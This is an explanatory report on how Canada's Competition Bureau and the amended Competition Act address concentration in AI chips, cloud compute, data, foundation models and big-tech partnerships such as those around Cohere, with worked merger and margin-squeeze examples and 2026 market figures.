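# Competition Bureau Canada on concentration in AI compute, data and foundation models

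## The Competition Bureau, its powers and the layers of the AI industry

Canada's Competition Bureau, which enforces the country's competition law, worries that the firms controlling scarce inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) may also compete with the developers who need those inputs. A company that rents out computing capacity and also sells its own AI models may have reason to overcharge rival model makers or give them poor service.

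The Competition Bureau raised this concern in *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024), a discussion paper that opened a public consultation in March of that year. The Bureau wrote that the paper was "not meant to predict any outcomes or provide any recommendations", and did not accuse any company in it of breaking the law.

### What the Bureau can decide

*Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), the Competition Bureau's note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes the agency as an independent law enforcement body with four enforcement directorates: mergers, monopolistic practices, cartels and deceptive marketing. Jeanne Pratt headed the Bureau as acting commissioner in October 2026, when she gave the interview in BNN Bloomberg's *Domestic competition vital in attracting investments, says Competition Bureau's Pratt* (2026). Her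 predecessor, Matthew Boswell, had campaigned for the stronger law she now applies.

The Bureau chooses what to investigate. It can negotiate a settlement, leave a deal alone, or ask a court to compel documents, data or testimony. It cannot block a merger or penalise a dominant firm on its own authority. "We cannot make orders ourselves", the Bureau wrote in its *Proposed Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (2025). The commissioner must apply for an order from the Competition Tribunal, a separate body with expertise in economics, business and law. Even a settlement with merging companies usually becomes binding only when it is registered with the Tribunal.

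Contested merger cases are rare. McCarthy Tétrault's *McT Competition Outlook 2026* reports no new merger challenges in 2025. In August 2026 the Bureau was trying to block one deal, involving canned and frozen vegetables, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau seeks to block Nortera deal for Green Giant* (2026).

### Three layers and one chatbot

The discussion paper divides the AI industry into infrastructure, development and deployment layers. The infrastructure layer consists of data and compute, which is the processing power, memory and storage needed to train and run AI models. Much of the compute comes from AI chips, which are processors suited to AI work, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Cloud providers rent out this capacity over the internet. In the development layer, large technology companies, start-ups and academic groups build the models. Many of these are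 foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. In the deployment layer, finished products reach customers.

One of the Bureau's examples is a chatbot. A hypothetical start-up building one would first gather text in the infrastructure layer. Some of this text is free on the web, and some is proprietary data, which a company controls and others need its permission to use. The start-up has no data centre, so it also rents compute from a cloud provider. In the development layer, it trains a large language model, a system that learns patterns in text and uses them to predict what comes next. In the deployment layer, it releases the chatbot.

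The start-up could take a shorter route by either paying for access to another firm's model or adapting an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run. Paid access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, would make the start-up dependent on the model's owner. If it adapted an open-weight model, it would still have to find compute.

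If the cloud provider also sells a chatbot, it is vertically integrated, meaning that it operates at several stages of production. It earns money when the start-up rents servers and loses money when the start-up takes a customer from it. If the loss is greater than the earnings, the provider stands to gain from foreclosure, which is conduct that cuts rivals off from inputs or customers, or worsens their terms of access. The Bureau mentioned two ways of doing this: refusing to supply, and narrowing the gap between the price of the input and the price of the finished product. The Bureau did not try to determine in the paper whether any provider treats Canadian developers this way.

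In *Chipping In*, a C.D. Howe Institute commentary, Schwanen (2026) uses the same three layers but describes the access problem as a "theoretical possibility". He also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission places data in the development layer. The layers describe the industry, but a legal case usually needs a narrower category, a market of products that customers treat as substitutes.

### The amended law and its draft guidelines

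Parliament amended the *Competition Act* three times in two years. According to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Updated Guide to the Far Reaching and Substantive Changes*, Bill C-19 became law on 23 June 2022, Bill C-56 on 15 December 2023 and Bill C-59 on 20 June 2024. Bill C-19 let private parties seek permission to bring abuse-of-dominance cases. Bill C-56 eased the test for abuse, added powers for market studies and removed a defence for mergers. Bill C-59 created a presumption against mergers that raise concentration past set thresholds, and further expanded private parties' ability to bring cases.

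How the Bureau will use these powers depends partly on its guidelines, which do not bind the Tribunal. The latest evidence indicates that the most relevant guidelines are still drafts. Fasken's *Competition Bureau Releases Proposed Enforcement Guidelines* (2025) dates the draft on anti-competitive conduct and agreements to 31 October 2025. Comments closed on 29 January 2026, according to Lexpert's *Competition Bureau seeks public feedback on anti-competitive guidelines*, which lists refusals to supply, margin squeezing and self-preferencing (a firm favouring its own products) among the topics. In April the Competition Bureau (2026) still listed finalizing its enforcement guidelines as work for the year.

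The proposed merger guidelines followed on 13 November 2025 and were still under review in July 2026. In the draft, the Bureau calls its 2011 guidelines current until a final text replaces them, but on its consultation page it offers the draft as information about how it enforces the amended law in the meantime. A company planning an AI deal would do better to read the draft, since the 2011 text predates the presumption.

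### Abuse of dominance

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Having market power is lawful, but section 79 of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) applies to the conduct of dominant firms. Dominance under this section means that one or more firms "substantially or completely control a class or species of business" in all or part of Canada.

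The commissioner used to have to prove dominance, anti-competitive intent and anti-competitive effect. Since December 2023, dominance plus either intent or effect has been enough for an order to stop the conduct, according to the Bureau's guide to the change (Competition Bureau, 2023). In a case based on effect, the harm to competition must also not result from "superior competitive performance", so a cloud provider that wins customers with faster servers faces little risk from such a case.

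If all three elements are proven, the Tribunal can impose heavier remedies. It can order a firm to sell assets if a ban alone is unlikely to restore competition. It can also impose a penalty of up to C$25 million (C$35 million for each later order) or three times the benefit from the practice, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't reasonably be determined, the maximum is the greater of the fixed amount and 3% of annual worldwide revenue, which would be the larger figure for the biggest cloud providers.

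Several of the anti-competitive acts listed in section 78 closely fit the AI industry. One is the margin squeeze. Suppose a provider charges a rival $8 for the compute behind each chatbot subscription and sells its own subscription for $9. A rival that matches that price has $1 left for staff, data and other costs. Another is the pre-emption of scarce facilities or resources that a competitor needs, with the object of withholding them from a market. Hoarding GPUs could qualify, but buying many GPUs to use them would be much harder to challenge on that ground because the provision depends on the buyer's purpose.

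Section 77 covers tied selling, where a supplier provides one product only if the customer also takes another. A cloud provider might, for example, supply computing capacity only to customers who also take its model. The Tribunal can act if a major supplier's tying is likely to lessen competition substantially, for instance by impeding a firm's entry. It must not act if the tie is reasonable given the technological relationship between the products, and a provider that sells chips, cloud and models as one system would surely argue that its tie is reasonable on this ground.

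### Private cases and market studies

Under section 103.1 of the *Competition Act*, as it stood in March 2026, a developer or anyone else may ask the Tribunal for leave to bring a case without waiting for the commissioner. The case may concern abuse of dominance, tied selling, refusal to deal or certain agreements between firms. The Tribunal may grant leave if the conduct directly and substantially affects at least part of the applicant's business, or if it considers the case to be in the public interest. This wider access took effect on 20 June 2025, the date given in the Competition Bureau's *Significant changes to strengthen the Competition Act become law* (2024). In an abuse case, a successful applicant can also receive money, up to the value of the dominant firm's gain, if the Tribunal finds both intent and effect.

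The Tribunal will not consider giving a private party leave to bring a case while the commissioner has an inquiry open into the same matter, and private parties cannot challenge mergers this way. The first applicant to rely on the public-interest route wanted to argue that Google had protected its dominance in search through default agreements with Apple and others, according to the Competition Tribunal's *Order and Reasons*. The Tribunal dismissed the application, the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) reported in January.

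A market study examines how competition works in a sector without accusing any firm of breaking the law. The Bureau once had to rely on public material, its own files and what companies volunteered. The Competition Bureau (2024) noted that it can now ask a court to compel information, and that it will open an investigation if it comes across evidence of a breach. Section 10.1 of the *Competition Act* gives the responsible minister a good deal of control over the process. The commissioner must consult the minister, publish proposed terms of reference for at least 15 days of comment, and then get the minister's approval for the final terms. The minister also sets the deadline, at most 18 months, with extensions of up to three months at a time. In its AI paper, the Bureau asked which parts of the sector would make useful subjects for a market study.

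### When a minority stake is a merger

Large technology companies often form partnerships with AI developers, in which they provide money, compute or distribution in return for rights but stop short of full acquisition. Some of these partnerships count as mergers in Canada. Section 91 of the *Competition Act* defines a merger as gaining "control over or significant interest in" all or part of a business. Control generally means more than 50%, but the section sets no percentage for a significant interest.

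The Bureau's proposed test is whether the buyer gains the ability to materially influence the target's competitive behaviour, or an incentive to materially change its own. Voting rights and access to the target's confidential information are both relevant. Even without a purchase of shares, a loan, supply or distribution agreement outside the ordinary course of business can be a merger if it brings material influence. A contract in which a cloud provider gives a developer years of compute in exchange for a say over which other clouds the developer may use could therefore qualify, while an ordinary server rental would not.

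A partnership that falls outside the definition may still come under the Act's provisions on agreements. Since December 2024, those provisions have covered deals between firms that do not compete with each other, if a significant purpose of the deal is to harm competition and the deal does so substantially.

### The merger presumption, worked through

The test for a deal that counts as a merger is whether it substantially prevents or lessens competition, or is likely to. Before December 2023, the merging companies could proceed with even a harmful merger if they showed that its efficiency gains outweighed the harm, but that defence no longer exists. In some cases, the companies now also carry the burden of proof.

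Section 92 of the *Competition Act* sets the thresholds with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. Five firms with 20% each give an index of 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The Tribunal must presume substantial harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merging firms' combined share above 30%. The firms can rebut the presumption on a balance of probabilities.

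If two model developers with 25% and 10% of a market merge, their joint share is 35%. The index rises by 35² − 25² − 10² = 500. Both conditions hold, so the presumption applies even if the rest of the market is fragmented. With thirteen other firms at 5% each, the index after the merger is only 1,550, but the joint share is still over 30%.

If a cloud provider with no competing model buys a stake in the 25% developer, no two shares in the model market combine. The index therefore does not rise, and the Bureau must prove harm without the presumption. It would have to show, for example, that the provider now has both the ability and the incentive to restrict other developers' access to compute. The Bureau notes in its draft that a merger between non-competitors can raise concentration later, by weakening rivals or driving them out. But to invoke the presumption on that basis, it would first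 need evidence that the weakening was likely, which is most of what it would have to prove without the presumption.

If the provider has its own model, the Bureau would usually start by screening the stake as if it were a full merger, and then look more closely at what the stake changes.

Purchases of very small firms can also fall outside the test. A firm with 30% of the market that buys a rival with 2% raises the index by 120 and meets the test, but buying a promising start-up with no sales doesn't raise the index at all. The Bureau can still argue that such a purchase prevents future competition. Section 93 lets the Tribunal consider network effects (a product gaining value as more people use it), barriers to entry (anything that makes it hard for a new firm to enter a market) and the entrenchment of leading firms.

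All of these calculations assume that the market has already been defined. Schwanen warns against defining AI markets too rigidly while the technology is changing, and the Bureau concedes in its draft that market shares are a weaker guide to lasting power where firms regularly overtake each other. The presumption is therefore likely to be most useful against mergers of established rivals and least useful for the partnerships that worry both the Bureau's critics and its supporters.

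The presumption does not apply to mergers that the companies notified or substantially completed before 20 June 2024, according to McCarthy Tétrault. The same amendments gave the commissioner three years after completion to challenge an unnotified merger, compared with one year for a notified one. If a cloud provider completed an unnotified purchase of a significant interest in a developer on 1 March 2025, the commissioner could challenge it until 1 March 2028. If the companies had notified the deal, the deadline would have been in March 2026.

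## The Bureau's economic reasoning on chips, cloud, data and model costs

These legal powers matter for AI only if control of an input gives a firm market power. In its 2024 discussion paper, the Competition Bureau considered how each input might keep newcomers out. It relied on other people's findings when it described chips and cloud computing as highly concentrated, and did not measure market shares itself.

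### Why a start-up may have to buy from a competitor

According to the Competition Bureau, a few large technology firms designed the chips that AI developers used most, and a similarly small number of firms manufactured them. Design and manufacturing costs were both high and rising steeply. Several other large firms were designing chips or planned to, but those chips help a start-up only if the firms sell them or rent them out.

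Data centres are expensive to build and run. A developer without one could use a public supercomputer, but the Bureau thought it would probably rent from one of the few large technology firms that were the main suppliers of cloud compute for AI. That firm might also be its competitor. The scarcity of GPUs in 2024 made this worse, because a provider that is short of chips has to decide whether to serve its customers or its own model team first.

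### Data, scale and feedback

Data looked like a smaller obstacle. Developers had trained large language models on billions to trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), mostly from public sources that a newcomer could also use. The Competition Bureau was more worried about the future, citing research suggesting that public text could run out within a few years, which would make proprietary data more important. Large technology firms already hold a lot of it from their other businesses, while everyone else would have to buy it. The Bureau could not tell how competitive the emerging market for such data would become.

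The Bureau also argued that the fixed cost of developing a model creates economies of scale. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that is $10 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $100 for a firm with 10 million. Foundation models also bring economies of scope, because a firm can use the same model in search, coding and customer service and spread the cost over all of them. The Bureau thought this could concentrate the market among firms that take part in many applications.

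A lead might also reinforce itself. If a chatbot improves with data from its users, it attracts more users, who generate more data. A model can also become more valuable as more products run on it. The Bureau wrote only that such network effects could arise. How much they matter depends on how much the extra data improves the model. If those gains level off early, a latecomer can catch up.

### How an integrated firm could shut out a rival

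A large technology firm could refuse to supply a rival or squeeze its margin. It could also tie a product it dominates to one in another market, although the Competition Bureau accepted that tying and bundling are common and often save costs. A platform could favour its own products over those of rivals, and AI could make this harder for consumers to spot.

A fuller example of the margin squeeze includes the integrated firm's own costs. Suppose the firm spends $50 on the compute behind one chatbot subscription and sells the same compute to a rival for $80. Each firm has another $30 of costs, and the integrated firm charges subscribers $100.

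| | Integrated firm | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $50 | $80 |
| Other costs | $30 | $30 |
| Total cost | $80 | $110 |
| Profit at a price of $100 | $20 | −$10 |

The rival is as efficient as the integrated firm at everything it does itself, but it loses $10 on every subscription if it matches that firm's price. To break even, it would have to cut its other costs to $20, a third less than the integrated firm spends.

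The squeeze also costs the integrated firm money. It earns $30 when it sells compute to the rival but only $20 when it sells its own subscription, so it earns $10 less from every customer who switches from the rival. It profits from the squeeze only if the rival's exit lets it charge more than $110, or if it gains in some other way, such as by stopping the rival from growing into a bigger threat.

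Several other things must be true before competition suffers. The rival must lack a good alternative. If another provider sold the same compute for $60 and switching were easy, the rival's total cost would fall to $90 and it could make money at $100. Customers must also see the two chatbots as close substitutes, because a rival whose product is worth $120 to them can charge enough to cover its costs. And losing this rival must leave too little competition, which is unlikely if five other strong developers remain. The price may also have an innocent explanation. In a shortage, $80 may be what the compute is worth, and the provider may charge a bank or a hospital the same.

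### Why some mergers may need more scrutiny

The Competition Bureau wrote that any merger involving a supplier of chips or cloud services could warrant additional scrutiny, because those markets were already concentrated. A rival mistreated by the merged firm can usually take its business elsewhere if there are many suppliers, but may have to accept worse terms if there are few. A merger can also give a supplier a new reason to mistreat rivals. A cloud provider with no model of its own gains nothing when a model developer fails, but it can gain once it buys a competing developer.

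Its other concern was that large firms might buy emerging competitors to prevent competition. Suppose a start-up expects to earn $1 billion on its own but would take $3 billion of profit from an established firm. The established firm could offer $2 billion for the start-up and both would be better off, even if the buyer then shut the product down. Customers would lose the lower prices or better service the start-up would have brought.

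secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. An authority applying the Bureau's reasoning would ask whether Nvidia could make the platform work less well with other firms' chips, and whether it would profit from doing so. Canada's presumption against mergers that increase concentration would probably be of little use, because the two firms mainly operate at different levels of the industry.

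### The Bureau's own counterweights

The Competition Bureau did not treat any of these problems as inevitable. Better training methods could get the same performance from less data. Synthetic data, which computers generate, could be cheaper and easier to get than proprietary data, though it can contaminate training sets and spread bias. Some research had found that it can lead to "model collapse", in which models deteriorate after training on other models' output.

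Open-source models could also help firms enter. The Bureau used that term for models whose code is freely available, whether or not they are also open-weight. The Bureau noted that a firm with a distinctive product might gain market power but might not keep it as new products arrive.

### Chip supply in late 2026

The premise that few firms supply AI chips has held up, but the size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), published on a Chinese business site, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90% in August. Schwanen gives almost the same figure for 2024. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts Nvidia's share at just over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 and about half of the chips sold. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026)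 put its share of computing power at about three-fifths in November.

Google probably accounts for much of the gap. It has the second-largest volume of AI chips but has mainly used them in its own data centres, so they add to the world's computing capacity but account for few sales to outsiders. The higher figure matters more to a firm that wants to buy chips, and the lower one to a firm that wants to rent them. Even a 60% share alone would add 3,600 to the concentration index in Canadian merger law, twice the 1,800 threshold.

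Nvidia's revenue was US$115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after direct production costs. Market power would produce a margin that high, but so might having the best product during a shortage.

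The shortage has also lasted. Epoch AI notes that advanced processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins a chip's parts have all been in tight supply since 2023. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, Epoch AI estimates. A new designer has to compete with them for production capacity. Nvidia's supply commitments recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, secwatch.observer reports, but its sales have doubled in a year, which gives it an obvious reason to order ahead.

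Chip design is more competitive than it was in 2024. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to outside customers, and AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion, according to Huxiu. That was about a sixteenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists shipments of Google's chips as doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Most of these rivals still depend on TSMC, so buyers' wider choice of designs has done little to ease the manufacturing bottleneck.

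### Cloud shares and ownership of compute

Cloud computing as a whole has not become more concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives worldwide shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google in the third quarter of 2026, or 61% together. Their combined share was 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has therefore returned to its level before the Bureau wrote its paper, while the market has grown from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. The 2026 shares give a concentration index of roughly 1,350, well below 1,800.

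That index covers everything businesses run in the cloud, including websites and storage, and it is global rather than specific to Canada. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures support the Bureau's premise better than the cloud shares do, but they overstate the five firms' share of the compute available to rent, since Meta isn't a major cloud provider and the others keep some capacity for themselves.

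More recent sales suggest that alternatives are growing. Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises in its latest quarter, up 195%, according to secwatch.observer. Those sales made up 44% of its data-centre revenue, compared with roughly 31% a year earlier, a share calculated from the growth rates. One new provider, CoreWeave, builds data centres where the Canadian developer Cohere secures GPU capacity, Schwanen notes. If such firms last, the condition that a squeezed rival has no other supplier will be harder to meet. But John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to become profitable and that he expected consolidation.

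Although supply has grown, the price of renting existing data-centre capacity in North America has risen by about 67% in four years, according to figures that Schwanen cites.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

The Bureau's point about fixed costs looks much stronger than it did in 2024. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. The cost of a single training run would therefore understate the cost of competing, particularly since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

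Efficiency has improved too, as the Bureau hoped. According to Epoch AI, the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. But it estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Each year it costs a newcomer less to match an old model but more to match the newest one.

Schwanen argues that proprietary data does not by itself give a firm an insurmountable advantage. But there are no figures for data comparable to the market shares for chips and cloud, so the Bureau's prediction that proprietary data will become more important is the hardest of its premises to test.

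### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the counterweight that has grown most. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, so political opposition may limit how much competition these models provide.

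Western companies offer alternatives. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

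For many products, a somewhat weaker and much cheaper model is good enough, which limits what the leading developers can charge. Such a model does less to address the Bureau's concern about compute, since a start-up that downloads Ergo may well rent the chips to run it from Amazon.

### Canada's public compute

The Bureau suggested in its paper that public policy could help firms enter the market by improving their access to compute. The federal government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2024 with C$2 billion, which Schwanen describes as a mix of incentives for private investment, public infrastructure and help with the cost of access. The 2025 budget allocated C$925.6 million to sovereign infrastructure, including C$800 million from the original C$2 billion. According to *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026), the strategy covers both public supercomputing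 and commercial-scale data centres.

C$2 billion is less than 4% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026. The money could give researchers and small firms a real alternative to renting from a competitor, but it won't pay for a Canadian developer to train a frontier model.

### Dependence without foreclosure

The situation the Bureau described for start-ups now applies to some of the world's largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google competes directly with Anthropic in models. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents capacity to both of them.

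Anthropic has grown despite this dependence. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the time it arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chip capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Google would be unlikely to supply that much capacity if it were trying to foreclose Anthropic. Like the integrated firm in the example, Google may earn more by supplying Anthropic than by trying to take its customers.

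A high market share shows at most that a supplier might be able to harm its rivals, not that doing so would be profitable or that the supplier has done it. To establish either, an authority would need to know what the supplier charges rivals and its own model team, who gets scarce chips first, and how easily the rivals could switch suppliers. Anthropic can make Google and Amazon compete for its business. A small developer in Montreal or Toronto has much less bargaining power, so its contracts would be better evidence for the Bureau than Anthropic's.

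## What the consultation told the Bureau, and the dispute over partnerships

The Bureau's consultation gave Canadian developers a chance to describe the terms on which they buy compute. It ran from 20 March to 7 July 2024 and drew 28 submissions from think tanks, academics, lawyers, consumer groups, industry associations, large technology companies and individuals (Competition Bureau, 2025). The Bureau summarised them in *What We Heard*, which its staff drafted partly with AI and published on 27 January 2025.

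### What 28 submissions can show

The Bureau also published the submissions, except where respondents asked for confidentiality. Hemmadi (2024), in *Tech giants say they're a boon to AI development*, an article for the Canadian news site The Logic, found no notable Canadian AI developers among the published respondents. The Bureau had asked specifically about Canadian firms' access to compute, data and models, so the public record lacks answers from the firms best placed to give them. Some may have responded confidentially or had no complaint, and others may not have wanted to criticise a supplier in public.

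Voluntary submissions are useful for deciding what to investigate. A customer can reveal a contract term that outsiders didn't know about, and an opponent can point out mistakes in the Bureau's reasoning. But submissions are poor evidence of how common a practice is. If four of 28 respondents complained about exclusive contracts, that wouldn't mean one developer in seven had signed one, because the respondents chose themselves and one of them, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, represents nearly 200,000 businesses. Respondents also didn't have to hand over contracts or prices, which the Bureau could seek through a court order in a market study.

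The Bureau drew four takeaways from the submissions. One was that investment by large incumbents is "an area to monitor" because they might use their market power to stifle competition. Another was that it remained to be seen whether existing law could deal effectively with the anti-competitive conduct that AI makes easier. Neither was a finding against any firm. Baker McKenzie's summary, *Competition Bureau releases report from public consultation about effects of AI*, notes that the Bureau did not define a relevant market in the report. The consultation's other main themes were algorithmic pricing and deceptive marketing.

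The Competition Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says the Bureau heard "mixed perspectives" on barriers to entry. Some respondents said large firms' control of cloud services, chips and proprietary data kept newcomers out. Others thought synthetic data and open-source models offered a way in.

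Respondents also told the Bureau that AI has higher marginal costs than other digital products. A chatbot uses compute for every answer, whereas another copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing. An AI start-up therefore has to buy more compute as it gains customers, and a bad compute contract costs it more as it grows.

### Are partnerships acquisitions by another name?

Partnerships were a minor topic in the Competition Bureau's 2024 discussion paper. The paper concentrated on mergers and the supply of inputs, and mentioned partnerships mainly as a way for firms to get data or AI models. Respondents to the consultation pressed the issue.

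Amazon had by then committed US$4 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft had pledged billions to OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. All three developers used their investors' clouds. Hemmadi reported that Amazon and Microsoft defended such deals, saying they helped keep the sector lively. Microsoft argued that start-ups got money, credibility and sometimes compute, while the larger firms got "strategic optionality" and a chance to build on innovation at a start-up's speed. It also told the Bureau that large technology companies were choosing to partner with start-ups rather than acquire them.

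The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank, said some of these partnerships looked like "acquisitions by stealth". It argued that the funding could bring "a high degree of indirect control" and asked the Bureau to examine whether the deals were mergers. Under Canadian law, a deal can be a merger if the investor gains material influence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also hired the co-founders of prominent AI start-ups and licensed the start-ups' models. Such deals can remove a competitor without anyone buying the company.

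Both sides could be right about the same deal. A start-up might be unable to train its model without a cloud provider's money, and the same contract might stop it from moving to a cheaper cloud later. The assessment depends largely on whether the provider would have invested without that restriction. A provider that builds a data centre for one developer has good reason to ask for a long commitment, but less reason to bar other clouds from ever hosting the finished model.

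Salesforce (2024), which sells business software, said that second kind of term could force customers who want the model to use the provider's cloud, even if they have already invested in another one or compete with the provider. If the developer can't meet a customer's rules on where data must be stored, the customer may have to buy the model and the cloud together from the provider, which can then dictate the terms. Other cloud providers would lose the chance to host the model.

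Suppose a bank runs its systems on cloud A, and the model it likes best is available only on cloud B. Moving would cost $3 million. If the model is worth $2 million more to the bank than the next best one, the bank stays on cloud A and forgoes that $2 million. If the model is worth $5 million more, the bank moves and pays the $3 million. Either way, the bank is worse off than if cloud A could host the model, and in the second case cloud B gains a customer without offering better or cheaper servers.

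Salesforce also worried that a provider's competitors might get a model late or in an inferior version. It warned that a provider could learn about its rivals' prompts and product plans through the developer it had funded. Ending exclusivity would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if the model were available on every cloud.

Salesforce had its own interests. Its products rely on other companies' models, and its venture fund had put $500 million into AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral. Salesforce was especially concerned about companies that combine cloud infrastructure with office and collaboration software. It didn't name any, but the description fits Microsoft, whose Teams competes with Salesforce's Slack. The submission lists terms worth looking for in partnership contracts, but it identifies no contract that contains them.

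At least one major partnership has since loosened. Schwanen cites OpenAI's range of partners beyond Microsoft as a sign that such collaborations are not one-sided, though a small developer would have less freedom to seek other partners.

### Cohere's suppliers and investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all named Cohere, a Toronto developer, as a leading competitor in foundation models. Hemmadi reported that Cohere presented itself as the independent choice, although in 2024 it used Google's cloud and its investors included Cisco, Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce. TechTarget compared Oracle's 2023 investment in Cohere to Microsoft's in OpenAI and Google's in Anthropic.

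Cohere has since added suppliers and investors. CoreWeave was to supply it with computing capacity from a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, according to a 2025 report that Schwanen cites. In August 2025, Cohere announced a $500 million funding round led by two investment firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital. AMD's venture arm and Nvidia also took part. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada joined a month later, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

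On 29 October 2026, Cohere announced the first part of a much larger funding round. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion and has not disclosed how much it has raised so far. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, is leading the round, joined by the Canadian government as a new investor and Nvidia as a returning one. According to Komo, a site that compiles company information, Schwarz also owns the cloud service STACKIT and backed Cohere's merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha.

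Cohere's backers include Nvidia, which sells the chips it needs, and Oracle and Schwarz, which sell the cloud services it needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not among the investors named in these sources. If Cohere raises the full C$7 billion, the round's investors will together get 16% to 20% of the company, depending on whether the valuation already includes their money. To judge how much influence Schwarz has, an authority would want to know about board seats, vetoes and any promise to use STACKIT, as well as the size of its stake.

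Customers seem to have a fair amount of choice. Sacra reports that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, in which the model runs in an environment reserved for the customer. If customers can choose where that environment is, they are less exposed to the lock-in that worried Salesforce.

Cohere's history gives some support to Amazon and Microsoft's argument, since the company has raised money from several suppliers without relying on any one of them. This is weaker evidence about other Canadian developers, few of which could attract so many investors.

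### How hard it is to enter

In *Consultation on artificial intelligence and competition* (2024), the Canadian Chamber of Commerce agreed that compute seemed "relatively concentrated" and that building enough of it to develop a foundation model could be prohibitively expensive. Both points help the Bureau's case, but the Chamber argued that concentration is an unreliable guide to competition, that new developers kept appearing, and that federal spending on compute would help smaller firms. It also thought that existing law could deal with tying, exclusive dealing and harmful acquisitions, and that new rules for AI would burden small competitors most.

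In *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar and Prabhakar (2024) likewise opposed intervention. They saw no clear sign so far of market failure, high barriers to entry or firms shutting out rivals. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, added that technical progress was reducing the cost and time needed to build and train models.

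The Chamber supported its view with a 2022 count of 1,696 AI start-ups in Canada. That figure covers the whole industry, including firms in finance, clean technology and the life sciences, many of which probably use other companies' models. A medical software firm could benefit from strong competition among ten existing models even if a company trying to build another could not get the compute it needs.

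The growth of new model developers is better evidence. ICLE and Macdonald Laurier (2024), an American and a Canadian research institute, argued that companies like OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic would not have grown as they did if incumbents could easily extend their dominance into generative AI. This is a strong argument that entry is possible. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also the best-known examples of partnerships, and they grew with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It is much less clear that a newcomer could reach the frontier without such a partner.

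Respondents agreed more about what governments should do. The Competition Bureau reported strong consensus that AI rules should be technology-neutral, and many respondents wanted the Bureau to do more research, including market studies. They suggested studying how partnerships and acquisitions affect market structure, among other topics, and asked for a consistent legal definition of AI. A federal bill might have supplied one, but it died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, Baker McKenzie notes.

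### Wait for evidence, or act early?

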